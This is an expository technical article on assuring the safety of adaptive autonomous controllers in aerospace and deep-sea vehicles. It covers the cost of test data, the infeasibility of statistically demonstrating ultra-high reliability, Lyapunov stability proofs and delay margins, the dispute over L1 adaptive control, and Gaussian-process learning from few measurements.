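# Safety assurance of adaptive autonomous controllers in aerospace and deep-sea exploration

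## Adaptive controllers and the cost of evidence about them

An automatic controller steers a physical system, called the plant, toward a desired state by measuring and correcting its behavior. Aircraft autopilots, satellite pointing systems and the depth-keeping systems of underwater vehicles all work this way. An adaptive controller also uses its measurements to change its own parameters during operation. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a controller will not cause an accident and judging whether that evidence is enough. This is unusually hard for aircraft, spacecraft and deep-sea vehicles because measurements on the real vehicle are few and expensive, and a failed test may destroy it.

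### The feedback loop

An airliner's autopilot might be set to hold the nose three degrees above the horizon. A sensor measures the actual angle, and the controller subtracts the measurement from three degrees to get an error. The controller uses the error and its recent history to compute a deflection for the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft responds, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. In the simplest case, the deflection is the error multiplied by a constant, called the gain. The nose returns slowly if the gain is too small, while too large a gain makes it overshoot in both directions and may cause it to oscillate more and more widely.

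Engineers choose the gain using a mathematical model of the aircraft, which never quite matches the real one. Rushby's SRI International slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, list some of the differences: rivets, dents, paint and dirt on the surfaces, actuator performance, and weight and its distribution. Stability margins allow for small differences. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's overall gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the amount of extra phase lag the loop can tolerate before the same happens.

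### Four designs

A controller's margins do not cover the full range of conditions in a flight. The force on an elevator grows with the square of airspeed, so in air of the same density a given deflection produces four times the force at double the speed. A gain that suits the approach to landing is therefore far too high for cruise.

The traditional remedy is a fixed controller with scheduled gains. Engineers work out a set of gains for each flight condition, such as low, slow and heavy or high, fast and light, and the software looks up the set that fits the current condition. Rushby writes that there are often as many as 30 schedules, and each needs certification, along with the blending between them. This takes considerable work, but the table stays the same from one flight to the next and an assessor can read all of it.

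A classical adaptive controller adjusts its gains itself. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender: a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. An early method, which became known as the MIT rule, dates from 1958 and still shows the principle. A reference model, in effect an ideal aircraft in software, computes how the nose ought to respond to a command. Call the difference between the real and the ideal response *e*, and the adjustable parameter *θ*. The rule is

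dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

The derivative ∂e/∂θ gives the direction in which changing the parameter would move the error, and the minus sign moves *θ* the other way, so that the squared error shrinks. The adaptation gain *k* sets how fast the parameter changes for a given error. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a loop unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter, so they turned to update laws with stability proofs.

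An adaptive controller can identify an aircraft's parameters only when the aircraft's movement is varied enough to reveal them, a condition called excitation. In smooth cruise the nose hardly moves, so the measurements contain almost no information about how the aircraft would respond to a large command. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described the resulting conflict in 1960 and called it dual control. As Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise it, a good control action must both probe the system being controlled and treat it with caution, and too much of either interferes with the other. This is a problem for safety because the manoeuvres that yield the most information are often those a careful operator would rather avoid.

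A computer derives the control rule of a frozen learned controller from recorded data or from simulated trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the best-known trial-and-error method, the designer specifies a performance index and trains a neural network to approximate either the best attainable value of that index or the control policy itself. The controller's parameters do not change after it is approved for use. It is as constant in flight as a gain table, but an assessor cannot read a large array of network weights the way one reads a table.

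The remaining design keeps learning in service. It overlaps with classical adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov point to a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues whose title equates reinforcement learning with direct adaptive optimal control, and one of the adaptive flight controllers that Rushby sketches uses a neural network to adapt. The practical difference is how much an engineer settles beforehand. A classical adaptive controller typically tunes a limited set of numbers inside a structure that someone has analysed, whereas a controller that keeps learning may alter most of its behaviour. Regulators care chiefly about whether learning has stopped before the system enters service.

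### Why anyone wants adaptation

The demand for adaptive controllers came from aerospace. High-performance aircraft of the 1950s flew at such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that constant gains risked confining them to a small part of it. An aircraft's dynamics change even during a routine flight. An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its centre of mass moves. Ice changes the shape of a wing, which alters the lift and the effect of the control surfaces. A cargo drone handles differently once it has dropped its load. An underwater vehicle's buoyancy changes with the temperature and salinity of the water and with every rock sample it picks up, while uncharted currents push it sideways. For some vehicles, such as a capsule entering another planet's atmosphere, engineers know the aerodynamic forces only roughly before the first flight.

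Coping with damage is the most dramatic reason for using adaptive control, and the most doubtful. Advocates often cite two airliner accidents: the DC-10 at Sioux City, whose crew steered with engine thrust after losing all hydraulics, and a Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh whose rudder swung to its limit. Rushby replies that in both cases a better aeroplane is the preferred solution. He adds that certification for damaged flight must start from some assumption about the damage. He considers a useful assumption almost impossible to state, because any part of any flight surface might fail, and it might break off cleanly or stay attached and flap. He is much more supportive of adaptation that improves trim or reduces the number of gain schedules, provided that a simple, certified controller limits what the adaptive one can do.

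His objection to the damage case is weaker outside aviation. A better airframe can remove a weakness in the hydraulics, but engineers cannot design away an unknown current or know in advance how thin an atmosphere will be when a spacecraft arrives. The case for adaptation therefore rests mostly on ordinary variation in aircraft, and on ignorance of the environment in space and under the sea. In those last two settings, the people who most need an adaptive controller also have the least data for checking it.

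### What makes the data costly

The US Department of Defense publishes what it charges its own branches to borrow military aircraft. Its *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates* lists $14,818 per flight hour for an Air Force F-16D, $22,407 for a Navy F/A-18E and $35,468 for an F-15C or D. These rates cover operation and maintenance. A flight-test programme must also pay for instruments, test engineers and usually a second aircraft to fly alongside. Uncrewed aircraft can be far cheaper. The Air Force's MQ-9A drone is listed at $830 an hour.

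With a crew aboard, the risk to their lives limits testing more than money does. Rushby's slides list the fatal crash of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, among the bad experiences of adaptive control. Test teams therefore approach unfamiliar conditions in small steps, and they spend much of the flight time safely reaching the conditions they want to study.

Ships are often the scarce resource at sea. Texas A&M Galveston's *Vessel Operations Rates FY 2026* (2025) lists a rate of $12,000 a day for outside users of a 68-foot catamaran that can take eight people overnight, up to 200 nautical miles offshore. Deep-sea work generally needs a larger ship, and there are few of them. UNOLS (2026), which coordinates the US academic research fleet, reported a survey in which about 47 percent of respondents had delayed fieldwork for lack of global-class vessels, the largest in that fleet.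 The share among all ocean scientists may well be lower, because people who answer a survey about ships are likely to need one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 2026) listed 193 operating days for the *Atlantis* and 269 for the *Sikuliaq*, and vehicle engineers must compete with all other users for those days. According to the National Academies, the average cost of a ship day in the academic fleet doubled between 2000 and 2008.

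Evidence about adaptive controllers is especially hard to gather from spacecraft. A launch usually carries one copy of a design, nobody brings it back for inspection, and a mission to another planet may have no successor for a decade.

Distance makes tests riskier by limiting an operator's ability to intervene. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. Seawater absorbs radio within a short distance, so ships communicate with submerged vehicles by sound, which travels at roughly 1,500 metres a second and takes four seconds to reach a vehicle 6,000 metres down. The link may fail altogether under ice or behind a ridge. Operators therefore learn of a control failure after it has happened, if at all.

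Finally, a test team cannot arrange particular weather or sea conditions, however large its budget. It may wait all winter for one form of icing, and it cannot reproduce an earlier ocean current. This delays testing and also limits what the results can show statistically. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that no method of the time could use a figure from one environment to derive a figure for another. A hundred flights in calm conditions are therefore weak evidence about the first flight in rough conditions.

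### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose, generously, that the test conditions do match those of service and that every test goes well. If each mission fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a controller with failure probability *p* would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing it:

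(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, hence n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure probability of 1 percent per mission, the exact answer is 299 missions. A test plan that allows for one failure needs 473 missions, and if that failure occurs, the operator must also investigate its cause and pay for a new vehicle.

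At the defence rate, 299 one-hour flights in the F-16D would cost about $4.4 million, which a large programme can afford. The same number of dives, at one a day, would take more than a year and a half of the *Atlantis*'s operating days. Testing can therefore come close to providing enough evidence for an uncrewed vehicle whose owner will accept losing one in a hundred, but only if the owner is rich and the controller does not change after testing begins.

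Airliners have to meet a different standard, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure formally excludes software faults, but they find it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify other risks. They also argue that the figure is not absurd. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that is for only one of the many systems on board.

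For a constant failure rate *λ* per hour, the chance of *T* hours without failure is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives *T* ≈ 3/*λ*. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *T* is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft would need about 340 years. Even at the drone's $830 an hour, the flights would cost about $2.5 trillion.

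Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached the same impasse by a slightly different argument. The two NASA researchers took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission and calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce the first failure. With one test article, it would take 10 billion hours, more than a million years. With 10,000 articles, it would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

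They then ruled out the obvious alternatives. One is to test, repair each fault and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to data from six programs and found that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe diminishing returns in the testing of a real command-and-control system. Its estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while the accumulated test time rose nearly twelvefold, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed first.

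Another approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million executions, then at one execution a second the system fails with a probability of about one in a hundred million per hour. This calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Demonstrating independence at the required level would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

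The formulas above assume that *p* stays constant. Butler and Finelli observe in a footnote that a system whose failure probability varies with time needs even more testing, because the tester must estimate that probability afresh for each point in the mission. An adaptive controller is such a system by design, since it changes its parameters in flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability without limit, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time. A parameter update in service is also a modification, but the next update arrives long before the new version has run for a year. The comparison with repairs is not exact, because a good adaptive design restricts what an update can do. But the safety argument then depends on that restriction, which hours of testing do not establish.

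Littlewood and Strigini also tried a Bayesian calculation as an alternative to the 95 percent confidence bound, which could be considered needlessly severe. The calculation starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t* hours without failure should give even odds that the system will survive another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can therefore conclude very little about the next million. Sound prior evidence can reduce the number of trials needed, but it has to come from a source other than those trials.

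Both papers conclude that extreme reliability cannot feasibly be demonstrated before a product enters service, but neither claims that it is unattainable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some products have very high design reliability, as operating statistics from many copies show. Those statistics are available only after years of service, however, and approval has to come first. More than thirty years of faster computers have not changed the conclusion, because it depends on the number of hours required, not on the difficulty of the calculation.

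The remaining evidence must come from proofs that the control loop stays stable, statistical methods that derive guarantees from few measurements, simulation, and protective components that limit the harm a faulty controller can do. Flights, orbital experiments, sea trials and the records of lost vehicles are still essential, mainly for checking the assumptions behind this other evidence.

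## Stability proofs and the effect of fast adaptation

Engineers can prove stability from equations, without testing a vehicle. The proof can cover every starting condition and every value of an unknown parameter, which no number of flights can do. But it holds for a real vehicle only as far as the equations do. In adaptive control, a real vehicle can behave very differently from the equations. The standard proofs allow a controller to adapt at any speed, but fast adaptation can make a control loop unstable on real hardware.

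### Model reference adaptive control

The standard design is model reference adaptive control, a descendant of the MIT rule. Suppose that *x* is an aircraft's roll rate and that it obeys

dx/dt = a·x + u

where *u* is the control input and *a* is a constant that the engineer knows only to lie between −1 and 1. The engineer begins by choosing a reference model, here with *r* as the pilot's command:

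dxₘ/dt = −3xₘ + r

The next step is to find a controller that would reproduce this behaviour if *a* were known. Choosing u = θx + r turns the aircraft's equation into dx/dt = (a + θ)x + r, which matches the reference model when θ equals the ideal value θ* = −3 − a. Annaswamy and Fradkov use the term "matching condition" for the requirement that such a value exists.

Since nobody knows *a*, the flight computer starts from a guess for *θ* and corrects it in flight. It subtracts the reference model's output from the measured roll rate to get the tracking error e = x − xₘ, and changes the parameter at the rate

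dθ/dt = −G·x·e

where *G* is the adaptation gain. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, both *x* and *e* are positive, so *θ* becomes more negative and the feedback gets stronger.

This update law resembles the MIT rule, but engineers derived it by working backwards from a stability proof and choosing the law that would make the proof succeed. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the function the MIT rule is meant to minimize included the performance error but left out the parameter error.

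### The Lyapunov argument

The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a single number calculated from the state of a system. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction is an example. An engineer who finds such a function can show that the system will not diverge without solving its equations of motion.

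A simpler plant than the aircraft shows the whole argument. An underwater vehicle is trying to hover over a spot on the seabed, and *x* is its distance from the spot along one axis. It controls its speed through the water, *u*, while an unknown steady current *d* carries it along:

dx/dt = u + d

The controller steers back toward the spot and subtracts its estimate of the current, written d̂. It raises the estimate for as long as the vehicle is displaced in the positive direction:

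u = −x − d̂, with d(d̂)/dt = G·x

Take as the Lyapunov function a sum of the squared position error and the squared estimation error:

V = x²/2 + (d̂ − d)²/(2G)

Its rate of change follows from the equations above:

dV/dt = x·(−x − (d̂ − d)) + (d̂ − d)·x = −x²

The terms that contain the estimation error cancel, and *G* disappears. *V* therefore falls whenever the vehicle is off the spot, for every positive *G*. *V* stops falling momentarily when *x* passes through zero, but the vehicle cannot stay there while the estimate is wrong, because the uncorrected part of the current pushes it away. Both errors must therefore shrink to zero. Nobody can calculate *V* during the dive, because it contains the unknown current, but the proof only requires that *V* exists.

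The same function also shows a benefit of fast adaptation. If the vehicle starts on the spot with an estimate of zero, *V* starts at d²/(2G) and never rises above that, so the position error never exceeds |d|/√G. In a current of 1 metre per second, the vehicle stays within 1 metre of the spot for G = 1 and within 10 centimetres for G = 100.

The proof for the aircraft works the same way, with V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2G) and dV/dt = −3e². The tracking error goes to zero, but θ need not reach its ideal value. If the aircraft hardly rolls, many values of θ produce the same motion. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider this an advantage, because the controller behaves acceptably before it has learned anything accurately. It also causes problems, which the next sections describe.

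### The delay margin

The estimate d̂ is just *G* times the accumulated position error. The controller is therefore what engineers call a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the error and to its integral over time. With *s* as the usual symbol for differentiation, and 1/*s* for integration, the signal that travels once around the loop is multiplied by

(s + G)/s²

To find the delay margin, an engineer looks for the frequency *ω* at which a sine wave comes back around the loop with its amplitude unchanged. Here that means ω⁴ = ω² + G². At this frequency the phase margin is arctan(ω/G), and a delay of *τ* seconds adds a phase lag of *ωτ*. The loop therefore reaches the edge of stability when

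τ = arctan(ω/G)/ω

| Adaptation gain G | Largest position error after a 1 m/s current appears | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adaptation) | 1 m, permanently | 90° | 1.57 s |
| 1 | 0.55 m | 52° | 0.71 s |
| 10 | 0.25 m | 18° | 0.097 s |
| 100 | 0.09 m | 5.7° | 0.010 s |

A hundredfold increase in *G* cuts the position error to a sixth and the delay margin to about a seventieth. Sound takes a tenth of a second to travel 150 metres through water, so a vehicle that gets its position from an acoustic beacon at that distance would already be unstable with *G* = 10. With *G* = 100, one cycle of a control computer that runs 50 cycles a second would last twice as long as the delay margin. The gain margin does not reflect this loss of delay margin, because it is infinite for every positive *G* in this example.

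The proof and the table do not contradict each other, because the proof assumes that the control acts at once. If the command takes *τ* seconds to have an effect, the terms in dV/dt no longer cancel. The vehicle is responding to the estimate as it stood *τ* seconds ago, and the estimate has since changed by *G* times the integral of *x* over that interval. When *x* changes little during the delay, the result is approximately

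dV/dt ≈ −x² + Gτ·x²

The second term outweighs the first once *Gτ* exceeds 1, which is why the delay margin is close to 1/*G* for large gains. A slow thruster limits the gain in a similar way. If its thrust approaches the commanded value with a time constant *T*, the loop is stable only when *GT* is less than 1, so the gain must be below 5 when the time constant is 0.2 seconds.

This calculation is possible because the hovering example is linear. The aircraft example is nonlinear because its control input contains the product of *θ* and *x*, both of which vary. The ordinary phase margin applies only if *θ* is held fixed. The delay that a nonlinear adaptive loop can tolerate is much harder to calculate.

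### Failures outside the assumptions

Stability proofs for adaptive control existed by the end of the 1970s, and counterexamples followed almost immediately. In the best known, Rohrs and co-authors simulated a standard adaptive controller on a plant with fast dynamics that the design model omitted, and the loop became unstable. Every real vehicle has such dynamics, for instance in its actuators and flexible structure. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites this work alongside results by Egardt and by Ioannou and Kokotovic, which also show that unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances can destabilise an adaptive controller.

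In the aircraft example, suppose the control input passes through an actuator that the design model ignores, with a natural frequency of 15 radians per second and critical damping. If *a* is 1, the loop with the actuator is stable at the ideal *θ* of −4 but becomes unstable when *θ* falls below about −26. The original proof contains no such limit because, without the actuator, the loop stays stable under even stronger feedback. The update law also does nothing to keep *θ* above this limit.

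Parameter drift can carry *θ* there. When an aircraft is in level flight with no roll command, the reference model's output is zero, so the tracking error equals the measured roll rate and the update law becomes dθ/dt = −G·x². The right-hand side is never positive, so any sensor noise or turbulence pushes *θ* in the same direction throughout the flight. With G = 10 and fast sensor noise of typical size 0.1, *θ* falls by about 0.1 every second, going from −4 to −26 in less than four minutes. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this to the wind-up of an ordinary integral controller. Tracking looks good for most of that time, so a quiet flight record is poor evidence that *θ* has a safe value.

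Another failure, called bursting, occurs when the plant's movement provides too little excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov give an example from Anderson's 1985 work. The plant moves in discrete steps, and its next output is *a* times the present output plus *b* times the control input. The controller has two adjustable parameters, one that multiplies the output and one that multiplies the target. While the output sits at a constant target, many pairs of parameter values hold it there equally well, and the controller cannot distinguish between them from the measurements. Small disturbances gradually move the parameters from one pair to another. Eventually the factor that multiplies the output from one step to the next approaches −1, and the output starts to oscillate. The oscillations provide enough information for the parameters to readjust quickly, and the plant settles down, after which the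 drift can begin again.

An operator could prevent both failures by keeping the plant in constant motion. Annaswamy and Fradkov state that, for one class of systems, all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant multiple of the largest disturbance. Larger disturbances therefore call for larger deliberate movements, which worsens Feldbaum's conflict between probing and caution.

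### Repairs to the update law

The alternative is to alter the update law, which engineers commonly do in four ways. One is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the tracking error is small enough that noise and disturbances could explain it. This prevents the drift in level flight if the designer has a trustworthy bound on the disturbances, but it leaves a small error uncorrected.

Leakage counters drift by adding a term that pulls the parameter toward zero or toward a prior estimate. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that penalties on large weights in machine learning serve the same purpose. The pull continues even when *θ* is already correct, so leakage can itself cause bursts. In the aircraft example with *a* equal to 1, very calm air would let *θ* leak from −4 toward zero. Once *θ* passed −1, the feedback would be too weak to stabilise the aircraft, and the roll rate would grow until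 adaptation strengthened the feedback again.

Normalisation divides the update by a quantity such as 1 + x², so that a large signal cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in the parameter. Projection keeps the parameter within a range the designer fixes beforehand, whatever the plant does. The algorithm scales down any outward change near the edge of this range and blocks outward change at the edge.

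Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that projection is enough to deal with Rohrs's counterexample. Most earlier answers were qualitative or local, and many relied on excitation. Their result for a first-order plant holds for every starting error and every bounded command if the limit on *θ* satisfies two conditions. It must be wide enough to include the ideal value for every plant the controller might control, and narrow enough that the loop, with its unmodelled dynamics, is stable when *θ* is at the strong-feedback limit. For the aircraft and actuator above, any limit between 4 and 26 satisfies both.

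The interval between 4 and 26 is comfortably wide, but an engineer needs to know something about the actuator to calculate it. A slower actuator would narrow the interval and might eliminate it. The theorem therefore replaces the assumption that no unmodelled dynamics exist with the assumption that they belong to a stated class, which is much better because engineers can check it in ground tests.

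The same trade-off appears in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026), whose stability theorem holds as long as the unmodelled part of the dynamics stays below a threshold. A larger neural network in the controller can reduce the unmodelled part, but it can also lower the threshold. How these two effects balance is still an open question.

### L1 adaptive control and the dispute over it

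In the hovering example, one number determines both how fast the controller estimates the current and how strongly it reacts. L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, is meant to separate the two. A predictor runs a model of the plant in parallel with the real plant. An update law with a very high gain adjusts the disturbance estimate until the prediction agrees with the measurements. A low-pass filter then removes the high-frequency part of the estimate before it reaches the actuators. Engineers have flown the method on a subscale airliner model and a Learjet.

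The developers of L1 adaptive control claim that it guarantees eventual stability and also limits how far the plant's state and control input can depart, at any moment, from those of an ideal reference system. These bounds shrink as estimation gets faster. The designer must choose a filter so that the part of the uncertainty it fails to correct, after amplification by the desired dynamics, has a gain below 1. The method is named after the L1 norm, which measures that gain.

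Applied to the hovering vehicle, with a filter of bandwidth *k* and the original feedback −x kept in place, the method does what its developers promise. As the estimator gets faster, the control law approaches

u = −(1 + k)·x − k·∫x dt

With k = 10, the largest position error in a current of 1 metre per second is 0.08 metres and the delay margin is 0.13 seconds. The simple adaptive controller with G = 100 allowed a slightly larger error and had a delay margin of only 0.010 seconds. Making the estimator arbitrarily fast will not eliminate the delay margin, because the filter now sets it.

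The limiting formula, however, is a PI controller with two fixed gains, which an engineer could build without any estimator. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) generalises this result to linear plants with one input, a fully measured state and a known input vector. It proves that, for any estimation law, the L1 control signal equals the output of a fixed PI controller plus a disturbance caused by the estimation error. If the signals stay bounded, the disturbance dies away and only the PI controller is left. If that PI controller cannot stabilise the plant, neither can the L1 controller.

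The proof depends on the filter in L1 control. An ordinary adaptive controller also converges to a linear controller in favourable conditions, but the linear controller's gains depend on the unknown parameters, so engineers could not have built it in advance. The filter removes this dependence. Ortega and Panteley conclude that the high adaptation gain only makes the disturbance disappear faster, and they attribute the method's practical successes to the well-known robustness of PI control.

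They also dispute the claimed bounds, which do not include the tracking error itself. The bound on the prediction error assumes that the predictor starts from exactly the same state as the plant. The size condition on the filter is more restrictive than the stability condition for the PI controller, and even some first-order plants cannot meet it. An unstable plant may need a high-bandwidth filter, whereas robustness requires a low-bandwidth one. Users of the method still face this conflict. *A fuzzy logic feedback filter design tuned with PSO for L1* (2018) proposes retuning the filter continuously during operation to achieve both fast adaptation and robustness, which makes the filter adaptive although it was supposed to be fixed.

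Hovakimyan's group had conceded part of the central point in 2011, when the abstract of one of its papers described L1 controllers as approximating an implementable non-adaptive linear controller. The group argued that the two architectures were still fundamentally different because the limiting controller requires an explicit inverse of the desired dynamics, while the L1 estimation loop computes an approximate inverse as it runs. Ortega and Panteley quote this argument and reply that for first-order plants the limiting controller is exactly their PI controller. They add that the 2011 derivation neglects the effects of initial conditions, which is unsafe in a nonlinear system.

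*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies L1 control to power networks, defends the method against a separate critique of its robustness. It argues that the critics misplaced the filter in their analysis and wrongly concluded that it reduces robustness to unmodelled dynamics. It accepts that very high gains make the estimator's equations numerically stiff, meaning that their solutions include changes much faster than the motion of interest, but argues that this can be remedied. None of these points affects the equivalence with a PI controller.

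The critics' argument is more convincing for the linear plants that the theorem covers, but their result helps safety assurance. If an L1 controller behaves almost like a known linear controller, an assessor can calculate the linear controller's margins by ordinary methods and then needs only a bound on the remaining disturbance. A developer would still have to justify including the estimator in the vehicle.

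### A guarantee about probability distributions

Hovakimyan's group has since extended the architecture to nonlinear plants with random disturbances, which the PI theorem does not cover. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) compares two random processes. One is a nominal model of the vehicle, which the designer knows completely. The other is the true vehicle, which follows the same equations plus an unknown force and an unknown source of noise, and both may depend on the state. The controller again consists of a predictor, an update law and a low-pass filter.

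The guarantee is that the probability distribution of the true state always stays within a radius *ρ* of the nominal distribution, measured by the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The designer can calculate *ρ* before the vehicle moves, so a mission planner can use the nominal model and add a safety margin.

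The size of that margin depends on how rare a failure has to be. Suppose the distance of order 2, which averages squared displacements, is below *ρ*. Then the chance that the vehicle is inside an obstacle at a given moment is at most the chance that the nominal vehicle is within a distance *r* of an obstacle, plus (ρ/r)². To reduce the second term to one in a hundred, *r* must be 10 times *ρ*, and to reduce it to one in a billion, *r* must be more than 31,000 times *ρ*. Gahlawat and colleagues also allow distances of higher order, which reduce this factor considerably. With order 8, the factor for one in a billion is about 13, although *ρ* itself is then larger.

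The guarantee also applies only to each moment separately. Gahlawat and colleagues note that a tube of distributions, one for each moment, differs from a distribution over whole trajectories. A vehicle's chance of hitting an obstacle at some point during a dive can be much higher than its chance of being in contact with one at any given second.

They assume less than earlier methods in some respects. The unknown force may grow in proportion to the state, and the unknown noise roughly with the state's square root, so neither needs a fixed upper limit. Neither needs a known mathematical form, and the controller requires no training data. But the designer must measure the full state and know exactly how the controls act on it. The nominal model, without noise, must also be contracting, meaning any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially at a known rate. That rate must exceed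 a bound on the unmatched uncertainty, the part of the unknown force that the controls cannot directly oppose, such as a sideways current on a vehicle that has only a stern propeller.

The designer must also supply more than twenty constants, including limits on the size of the unknown force and noise and on how abruptly they change with time and state. These are numerical claims about vehicle behaviour that nobody has modelled. The radius is calculated from whatever constants the designer enters, so if one is too small, the radius is too small as well.

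### From the equations to the vehicle

A stability proof shows that a real vehicle's errors will stay bounded or die away if the vehicle satisfies the proof's assumptions. The conclusion involves no sampling error, and a computer can check the reasoning. Rushby reports that his colleague Ashish Tiwari has used Lyapunov functions to mechanically verify properties of one form of model reference adaptive control. Rushby also sketches a way to divide the proof into two halves. One shows that the conventional part of the controller guarantees stability if the adaptation is small, and the other shows that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part behaves well. Each half relies on the other, so a disturbance large enough to invalidate one can invalidate both.

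Stability is also weaker than safety. A theorem that guarantees bounded errors still holds if the bound is 50 metres, which is of little use to a vehicle working 5 metres above the seabed. An assessor therefore needs the bound's numerical value, which depends on measured quantities even where its existence does not.

Bench tests on the ground can measure several of these quantities, including the worst-case delay from sensor to actuator when the computer is busy, how quickly the actuators respond, and where they reach their limits. These limits matter because most textbook proofs assume unlimited control. If the aircraft in the earlier example has *a* equal to 1 and its control input cannot exceed 5, a roll rate above 5 will keep growing whatever the controller does. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes more generally that guarantees hold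 only in part of the state space when there are unmodelled dynamics and such constraints. The assessor must then show that the vehicle stays in that part.

The proofs also assume that the designer knows the direction in which each control acts on the moving vehicle and the range within which the unknown parameters lie. An update law with the wrong sign increases the error it should correct. Tests in wind tunnels and towing tanks can supply much of this information, and a few careful flights or dives can check it.

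The hardest assumption to support is the bound on disturbances, which determines the width of a dead zone, the excitation a controller needs and the constants in L1-DRAC. Measurements show only the disturbances that occurred during recording. For example, a month of current-meter readings gives the strongest current of that month, but the proof requires a limit that the current will not exceed on any later dive.

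## Guarantees for learning from few measurements

A stability proof depends on bounds that engineers must often measure on the vehicle itself, which means facing Feldbaum's conflict between probing and caution. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how much a controller can learn from a given number of measurements, and how much of that it can learn without taking any unsafe action.

### A gentle test and a strong one

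Suppose an underwater vehicle's thruster produces an acceleration *b·u* for a command *u*, and weed or wear has changed *b*, the thruster's effectiveness. The vehicle applies a command of size *a*, measures the acceleration with random noise of standard deviation *s*, and divides the reading by *a*. The average of *n* independent trials estimates *b* with a standard error of

s/(a√n)

With s = 0.05, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 trials with a command of 0.1, but only 4 with a command of 0.5. If each trial takes 30 seconds, the weaker command requires 50 minutes of testing and the stronger one 2 minutes. But the stronger command also moves the vehicle about five times as far, which matters when it is a few metres above the seabed.

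Averaging removes only random errors. If a steady current adds 0.01 to every reading, it shifts the estimate by 0.1 in the gentle test and by 0.02 in the strong one, however many trials there are. Pushing alternately forward and backward cancels a steady error but not the error from a current that turns halfway through, and a longer test gives the current more time to turn.

The two plans produce the same standard error because a²n equals 1 in both. Whether the gentle plan is safer depends on where the danger comes from. If the vehicle is safe as long as it stays within a metre of its starting point, a hundred small pushes are safer than four large ones. But suppose each push uses up part of a limited reserve, such as the fatigue life of a mounting, and the amount used is proportional to the square of the command. Then both plans use the same amount.

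### Gaussian processes and their confidence bands

Often the unknown is a whole function. A designer may not know, for example, how the sideways force on a hull varies with speed. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. Before any measurement, it gives the force at each speed a normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the forces at two speeds are correlated. In the widely used squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between two speeds a distance *d* apart is

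k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

The length scale *ℓ* describes how quickly the function can change. The function's values at nearby speeds are correlated, so a measurement at one speed also reduces the uncertainty at speeds close to it.

Suppose the force has a standard deviation of 1 newton before any measurement, and the vehicle measures it once with noise of 0.1 newtons. The remaining standard deviation at distance *d* is √(1 − k²/1.01).

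| Distance from the measured speed | Remaining uncertainty, ℓ = 1 m/s | Remaining uncertainty, ℓ = 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 N | 0.10 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 N | 0.26 N |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 N | 0.48 N |
| 2 m/s | 0.99 N | 0.80 N |

If the right length scale is 1 and the engineer enters 2, the model will give an uncertainty of 0.48 newtons at a distance of 1 metre per second, instead of the correct 0.80. The formula does not include the measured force, so a surprising reading does not change the uncertainty unless someone re-estimates the kernel.

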